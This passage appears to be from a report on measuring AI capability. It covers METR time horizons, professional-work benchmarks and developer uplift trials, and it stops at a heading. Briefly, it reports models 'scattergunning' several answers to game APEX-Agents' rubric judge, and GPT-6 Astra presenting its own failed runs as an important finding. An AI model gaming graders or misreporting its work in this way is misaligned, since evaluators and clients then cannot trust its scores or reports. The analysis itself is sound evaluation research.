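METR's 2025 suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of which take people eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that the suite also had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of that year's leading models fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to.

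In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

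| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

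The models had not changed. Most of the difference came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR's move to new testing software had a smaller effect. METR says the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The 95% interval for the new doubling time, 107 to 161 days, does not include the old estimate, although the new estimate is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

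### Why readings near the ceiling are unreliable

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the larger suite's ceiling in February 2026, only a few weeks after the suite was introduced. After a correction in March, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

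The interval is so wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the model. METR calculates it by drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. If a sample contains the harder long tasks, the horizon comes out at a few hours, but if it contains the easier ones, the curve may not fall to 50% until well beyond the longest task in the suite. That task takes less than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation.

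With so little evidence from long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the logistic curve, which short tasks strongly influence. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. When the model does fail one, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failing easy tasks can raise a model's horizon. In his research note for METR, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

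An error in METR's calculation had a similar effect. The fit used regularisation, which penalised steep slopes much more than it should have and made all the curves too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. When METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Its original February estimate for Opus 4.6 was therefore higher than 12 hours.

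Barry also tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| The same slope for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

Of all the curves Barry tried, the one that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

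The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the drop comes from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks, all of them public. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry suspects that the model is just good at optimisation tasks like these.

The correction for errors in human times is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest probably rank so high partly because somebody overestimated their length. To judge the effect, Barry added more errors to the data, watched how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to data with no errors, which gives a very rough result for any one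 model.

All four alternatives fall within METR's published interval, but they are all lower than 12 hours, and 7 or 8 hours seems a better guess. At that length, Opus 4.6 would still have been a very strong model, but its lead would have looked smaller.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

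### Whether each doubling is the same step

METR assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that they allowed to rise at any rate but never fall. They could then estimate from the data how much a doubling adds to difficulty at each task length.

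The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So on METR's tasks, a model that can do 2-minute jobs is close to being able to do 30-minute ones. A model needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test whether the spline predicted better than a straight line, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Their best estimates beat the straight-line method on all 12 accuracy measures. The gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same curves, so this criticism has little effect on the recent figures.

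In the flat region, a modest gain in ability could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon, which affects how to read the earlier part of the trend. The doubling times since 2023 include that region because they start with GPT-4, whose time horizon was about four minutes.

Yet METR's published horizons track a more direct measure of ability surprisingly closely. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it to hours. After a simple rescaling, these estimates explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. They matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be better as a scale of ability than as literal hours. They would still be useful for comparing models, but would lose some of their appeal, because the purpose of using hours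 was to have a unit with a meaning of its own.

### Growth rates and levels

An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount changes every horizon but not the doubling time. If all of METR's experts had taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, and the trend line would only shift upward on the chart.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, treated the human task times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

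The reanalysis also counted failed human attempts. METR leaves these out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if somebody works for six hours without success, the task may well take more than six hours, and excluding that attempt makes the task look shorter. Including failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Most of Barry's adjustments lowered them, so the errors in the published levels may partly cancel out.

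ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, and the real growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

An error in METR's time estimates for long tasks would distort a trend measured over a short period more than one measured over a long period. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 7.7 doublings. If the long tasks really took people twice as long as METR estimates, there would have been 8.7 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be only roughly 11% shorter. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, both in 2025, is only 2.4 doublings. The same error would make that 3.4, and the doubling time would be roughly 29% shorter. If the long tasks instead took half as long as METR estimates, there would be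 only 1.4 doublings, and the apparent speed-up in 2025 could disappear.

METR accepts this. Kwa writes that the most important result was the long-run slope, not the exact horizon of any one model. Because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even substantial errors in the human times hardly change that slope. But Kwa also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because the human times for most of the longest tasks are estimates.

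METR's data can distinguish some growth trajectories more easily than others. METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to early 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It is much harder to tell a steady exponential from one that gradually speeds up, as Epoch AI also found. Jonas Moss, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, goes further and claims that the data cannot distinguish between growth trajectories, which is too strong if it includes every possible trajectory.

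Moss also claims that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The alternative curves that Barry tried at most doubled them.

Small differences in the trend produce very large differences in a forecast. Even if growth is exactly exponential, a 12-hour horizon could grow to anywhere from about 280 to 1,400 hours in two years, depending on where the doubling time falls within its interval. The range is wider if the growth rate is also rising. Kwa cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

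Some critics of the chart are really objecting to such extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work. METR did not measure these horizons.

### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Their new test suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended work.

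The trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is faster than the 131 days METR had estimated for models since 2023 but slower than the 89 days it had estimated for models since 2024. The new figure supports the fast pace of recent years but does not show further acceleration. It also fits the earlier readings. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would bring the horizon to about 46 hours in September.

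Progress was still faster than Cotra, an informed forecaster, had expected. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but it is harder to time people on them. Having four people attempt a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of expert work, and some of the attempts will fail. METR already had to estimate the length of most tasks over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising linearly with the logarithm of time on new, longer tasks. There may be another flat stretch, where a model could go from week-long to month-long tasks with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where a real gain in ability would barely lengthen the tasks it can do.

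Cotra doubts that measuring tasks by how long they take a person works at all for projects of several weeks. Debugging a single fault can take an hour and is almost impossible to divide among people, because each step depends on the one before, but several people can build separate parts of a month-long software project at once. METR tries to exclude tasks that split up easily, and does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. But if most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, there are few true month-long tasks to put in a test suite. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra expects this to fail in general, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

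METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, where a program cannot check the answer. In one task, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

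The models' failure to design a useful evaluation matters because designing evaluations is part of the research that AI would have to take over to speed up its own development. The failure is weaker evidence of how far the models are from being able to do this work. A verdict of "not useful" covers everything from a hopeless design to one that needed another day's work, so models could improve a great deal before the result changed. Scoring designs also takes researchers' time and depends on their standards, which makes it hard to collect enough results to show a trend.

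The two halves of the update are compatible, since developers can improve their models fastest on tasks that a computer can mark. Kwa had already acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate how well models do in ordinary use, because METR's tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones developers train on. METR had earlier found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

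## Tests built from paid professional work

Economic benchmarks use tasks taken from paid work or modeled on it. They rely on experts to judge the results or write the marking scheme, because a computer can check whether code runs but can't easily tell whether a client would accept a legal memo or a bathroom design. A score such as the share of freelance projects that a client would accept is meaningful outside the test. Real work is also so varied that models might take longer to reach top scores on these benchmarks than they did on exams.

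Three of these benchmarks have enough results to check the second idea. Two have lost usefulness about as fast as exams. The third has stayed useful longer, but it needs human judges and many hours of computing for each project.

### Three designs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of jobs. It includes 44 occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work, about five from each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the expert made in response. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

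Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and compares the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI had each model attempt 220 public tasks three times and had each attempt graded three times, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

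The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), who reviewed all three benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on a project and charged about $600. A few very long projects raise that average, and the median is 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. Most of the work is in design, video, architecture and audio, because judges have to be able to assess the result by looking or listening. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's,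 and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI, built APEX-Agents. Its 480 tasks are split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take place in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of more than 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says that professionals spent five to ten days building each workplace. Many of the files are irrelevant to the task, so a model has to find the ones that matter. In one task, it has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's papers and privacy laws from other jurisdictions.

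An APEX-Agents task takes an expert about two hours, and the answer is usually a piece of text. An AI judge marks the answer against a rubric, a list of things a correct answer must contain. A task counts as solved in the main score only if the answer contains every item.

### The scores so far

| Benchmark | First results | February 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5, different scoring) |
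| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, rebuilt test) |

GDPval was the first of the three to approach saturation. Its 74% came from human experts, but the 88.3% comes from a rerun by Mercor in which an AI judge scores each piece of work, so the two figures can't be read as a trend. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that the rerun uses 213 of the 220 public tasks and reports the average score. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, only 1.7 points separate the top five models on these tasks.

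Mercor also wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and models do much worse on them. Opus 5.5 falls from 88.3% on the public tasks to 75.8% on the new ones, Claude Fable 5.1 from 86.6% to 68.7%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 85.9% to 76.4%. The new tasks may be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't readily explain why models with nearly equal scores on the public tasks drop by very different amounts. Developers may have trained some models on the public tasks or on similar material, though with only 132 new tasks, some of the variation is probably due to chance. Mercor sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models fall short on new tasks.

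The new tasks also now show more progress than the public ones. Between Mercor's earlier table and the later one, the best score on the new tasks rose from 65.3% to 76.4%, while the best public-task score listed rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.5 and 0.2 units.

APEX-Agents was even shorter-lived. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported a top score of 24.0% in January, and by September Mercor had replaced the test with a new version of 240 tasks, whereas Humanity's Last Exam has lasted almost two years. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 30% to 84.2% exaggerates the models' progress. On the new version alone, the best score rose from 68.6% in September to 84.2% within about three months. The top three models are already within about four points of each other, and the margins of error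 are more than four points either way.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index can still rise a long way. They correspond to 6 projects out of 240 at release, 10 in February and 38 in July. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is 2.0 units of log-odds, compared with 1.1 for GDPval's rise from 47.6% to 74%, although progress on the Remote Labor Index looks slow beside the other two tests in percentage points. If scores follow the logistic curve, they are about to enter the range where percentages climb fastest.

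Longer freelance projects don't seem to be harder for AI than shorter ones. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the success rates of three new models stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. METR's time horizon depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer. With slopes like those METR found, the odds of success on a 40-hour project would be at least 70% lower than on a 5-hour one, and a drop that large should be visible even with only 38 successes. Current models can take minutes to finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or try out a video game as it runs. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects a model will complete.

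### Tasks that change with age

GDPval's tasks are less stable than mathematics exam questions because more than half of them involve research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found that two of the public tasks already depended on broken links. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that takes the test today can look up what happened.

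Missing sources make a task harder, while hindsight makes it easier. So far, these changes affect too few tasks to account for GDPval's rise from 47.6% to 74%. But 5% of 220 tasks is 11, enough to change the order of models less than two points apart. APEX-Agents avoids the problem by keeping models offline, but this excludes work that needs current information.

### Instructions that leave nothing to ask

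In all three benchmarks, a model receives one written instruction and hands in one result, and it can't ask the client questions or respond to comments on a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs. This setup is fairly realistic for freelance work, where the client usually sends a brief, but much less so for an office job, where finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models did worse.

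Bennett and colleagues found a similar weakness after they moved some of the necessary details in APEX-Agents into emails, spreadsheets and other documents. They told the models that useful context might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Both scored considerably higher on a task when they searched. Low scores on this version therefore partly measure a failure to look for information, which would not show up in a test that gave models all the details at the outset.

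Testing a model with a single instruction can also understate its ability. A model might produce a good advertisement after one round of comments from the client, but the Remote Labor Index would count its first submission as a failure.

### Weak scaffolds

Results on work in professional software are especially sensitive to the scaffold. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux system the testers used, so models had to use less capable free alternatives. In another set-up, models had to generate video with Google's Veo 3, and its trouble with lettering counted against them.

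The testers improved the software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4%, so the early set-up was not the main reason for the low scores. By July, models ran in the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers. The models could use more than 30 professional programs, control the mouse and keyboard, and use a graphics processor when they needed one, and they had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

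The rise from 4% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up. To separate the two, the testers would have to run an older model, such as Opus 4.6, in the July set-up. The gap between Fable 5 (15.8%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) is better evidence of a difference between models because both used the new scaffold. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so Fable 5 is very probably the stronger model. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50, a difference the Center for AI Safety justifies by Fable 5's higher price per token.

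Brand and Burnham suspect that the original APEX-Agents also understated what models could do. Its scaffold offered 79 tools, many of which only repackaged standard Python software that the models probably knew how to use directly.

Small changes to the instructions improved GPT-5's results on GDPval. More than half of the PDF files it produced contained stray black squares, a fault the model was already able to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, among other checks, the black squares disappeared and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

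### Judges and appearances

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, mainly because of the layout and formatting of its work, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Clients do pay for slides that look professional, but an hour may be too short for a grader to find a mistake deep in a spreadsheet, while a cluttered page is obvious at once. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits, such as OpenAI's use of dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

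In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a bathroom floor plan and realistic pictures of the finished room. Designers normally make such pictures from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws.

AI judges are much cheaper than experts, and at first they seem nearly as good. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%. The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge that could open the files in professional software. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate matched the human one of 3.3% for four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

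| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it put Opus 4.8 about 2.0 units of log-odds ahead of the earlier models, while the human judges put it only about 1.0 ahead. A trend line based on the AI judge would have shown a sharp acceleration that was mostly the judge's error. Checking a judge against experts once is therefore not enough, because newer models' work may improve more in appearance than in quality.

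Rubrics avoid some of this by listing specific facts, but models could still raise their scores on APEX-Agents without doing better work. In July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which it calls "scattergunning". This raised their scores because the judge checked only whether the right answer appeared. A banker who sent a client three different valuations would not get credit for including the right one.

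Mercor withdrew or withheld the scores of models that did this. In the new version, Mercor tells models to commit to one answer and uses a judge that gives no marks for hedging. Even with that warning, some older models lost more than 20% of their score because of the new rule.

The stricter judge also rejects more correct rubric items, 8.0% compared with 5.3% before. If those errors were independent, perfect work on a task with two items would pass only 85% of the time, about the same as the current top score. The errors are probably less frequent on ordinary answers than in Mercor's sample, which included many hedged answers, but the highest achievable score on APEX-Agents is still likely to be below 100%.

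### The professional's work as a ceiling

GDPval has a ceiling specific to tests that compare models with people. A narrow win over the professional counts the same as a large one, so once a model reliably wins on a task, further improvement can't raise its score there. Some tasks also give a model little room to beat the professional. For example, one task is to write an email about a government savings plan. If the professional's email is correct and clear, a model may only be able to match it.

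The way ties are counted can change the gap between models. In Brand and Burnham's figures, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. The models are 3 points apart if ties count as successes and 10 points apart if only wins count. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because nobody knows how high the win rate could go.

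Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, since testers can replace the human work with that of ever stronger models. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the Intelligence Index, has done something similar with GDPval-AA. It runs models on the 220 public tasks and has an AI judge choose between the work of two models, without knowing which is which. From many such contests it calculates an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

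p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

The scale uses the same logistic curve, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 points on the original version's scale, so it should win about 67% of the time.

Rating models against each other removes the ceiling, because a new model can always face opponents of similar strength, but it also removes the fixed reference. In the original version, ratings compared models only with each other, so they didn't show whether a professional would have done better. A model's rating can also change when its opponents do. *GDPval-AA v2*, a reference article on systems-analysis.ru, gives Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,818 in June 2026 and roughly 1,756 in July.

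In June, Artificial Analysis restored a human reference by setting the professionals' work at about 1,000 points and replacing the single AI judge with a panel of three. Taken literally, Fable 5's rating of 1,818 means it would beat a professional 99% of the time. When human experts did the judging in February, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied only 74% of the time. Fable 5 is newer and stronger, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

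A rough comparison suggests that the AI judges in GDPval-AA rated AI work more generously than human experts did. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have ratings on both the original scale and the new one, and their original ratings are 252 and 238 points higher. Adding a similar difference to the professionals' rating puts their work at about 1,245 on the original scale. GPT-5 at high effort was rated 1,294, slightly above the professionals. But in OpenAI's study it came behind Opus 4.1, whose work experts considered as good as the professional's less than half the time. The comparison is rough because the new version changed more than the scale, and the scaffold in GDPval-AA may have brought out more of GPT-5's ability.

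The human reference also becomes less useful as models get further ahead of it. A model that wins 98% of its contests with professionals is 676 points ahead of them, and one that wins 99% is 798 points ahead. One wrong verdict in a hundred can change the measured gap by more than 100 points. GDPval-AA can still rank the leading models, but it is a poor measure of how far they are ahead of professionals.

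### What the scores mean for real work

The argument for economic benchmarks is that their tasks can be valued in money. A task that takes a professional seven hours has a wage cost, and a freelance project has a price. If a model can do half of this work to a professional standard, the employer can estimate what that is worth.

OpenAI's paper considers an expert who asks a model to do a task, checks the result, and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. With one attempt by the model, the expert's average time is

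T = r + (1 − s)h

where r is the time needed to check the result, s is the chance that it is good enough, and h is the time the task takes without AI. Suppose that h is seven hours, checking takes one hour, and the model's work is good enough whenever it would win or tie on GDPval. At 47.6%, the average time falls to 4.7 hours, and at 74% to 2.8 hours. The expert works 1.5 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

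OpenAI also reported that models can do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time people spend checking the output. In this example, even a model that never failed would make the expert only seven times as fast, because checking would still take an hour. The score therefore has economic meaning only when combined with the checking time in actual use, which GDPval doesn't measure.

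A similar calculation for the Remote Labor Index gives a less impressive result. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 limit on each project, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the $600 that freelancers charged on average. The actual cost is lower because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that few projects would reach it. But a client would also have to find the 16% of results that are acceptable.

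The meaning of a percentage also depends on who chose and graded the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, where corporate law makes up a third of the tasks. It must have solved at least 47% of the legal tasks, even if it solved every banking and consulting task. Mercor scored the same model at 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers. Although both figures describe "real" legal work, neither measures the share of a lawyer's work that the model can do.

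Some testers disagree about which fields of work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI was wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models where they matter most, but it would be a poor way to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy.

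Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. But they conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate tasks to AI, not that AI can automate their jobs. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, giving instructions and checking results. All three benchmarks start after somebody has decided what needs doing and written it down, and stop before anybody has to fit the result into the rest of a company's work.

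Epoch AI has since tried to include more of that context by testing models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the ECI. A record score on a general index therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over even the individual tasks of a small research organisation.

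Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

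In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearer.

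Eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent office work in general, and Epoch's staff judged the work by their own habits and taste. But those staff also decide whether Epoch can hand over a task, so the result supports Brand and Burnham's distinction between helping with tasks and automating jobs. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save an employee time, though someone still has to find and fix its failures.

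The average score can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% even as AI does more of the work. A running count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would show that change.

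## Trials, surveys and records of AI at work

Epoch's staff chose the 11 tasks and decided how to mark them, so their experiment was still a test. Researchers can instead study work that people would do anyway and measure uplift, the change that using AI causes in a person's or team's speed or output. Uplift has no ceiling, since a better model can always make a programmer faster.

Measures of AI at work lag behind improvements in the models, because people take months to learn a new tool and companies take longer to reorganise around it. They also rise when more people use AI, even if the models stay the same. The most awkward problem is that people give AI different tasks as it improves, so last year's figure and this year's may describe different work.

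### A trial that found a slowdown

The best way to isolate uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

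METR reports that the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which means they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

METR measured the slowdown with early 2025 models, which are long out of date, and with 16 experts, who are not typical programmers. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured still matters, because much of the newer evidence depends on self-reports.

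### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

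The true effect was probably larger, because some developers kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had done this. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks of this kind out of a trial can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.8 hours with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show a saving of 4%.

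Other developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but its interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Timing tasks had also become harder, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily tell how long the first task took. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

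METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound. This is reasonable, but it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether it sped them up at all. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models cause "material acceleration". The direction is probably right, but the size is unknown, and the intervals for the first trial and for the returning developers overlap slightly.

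All of METR's proposed new designs have drawbacks. Short trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while, but they will become more expensive as work without AI takes longer relative to work with it. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest AI users, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but it would then have to choose those tasks itself, so the trial would have the same problems as a test.

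### Speed and value

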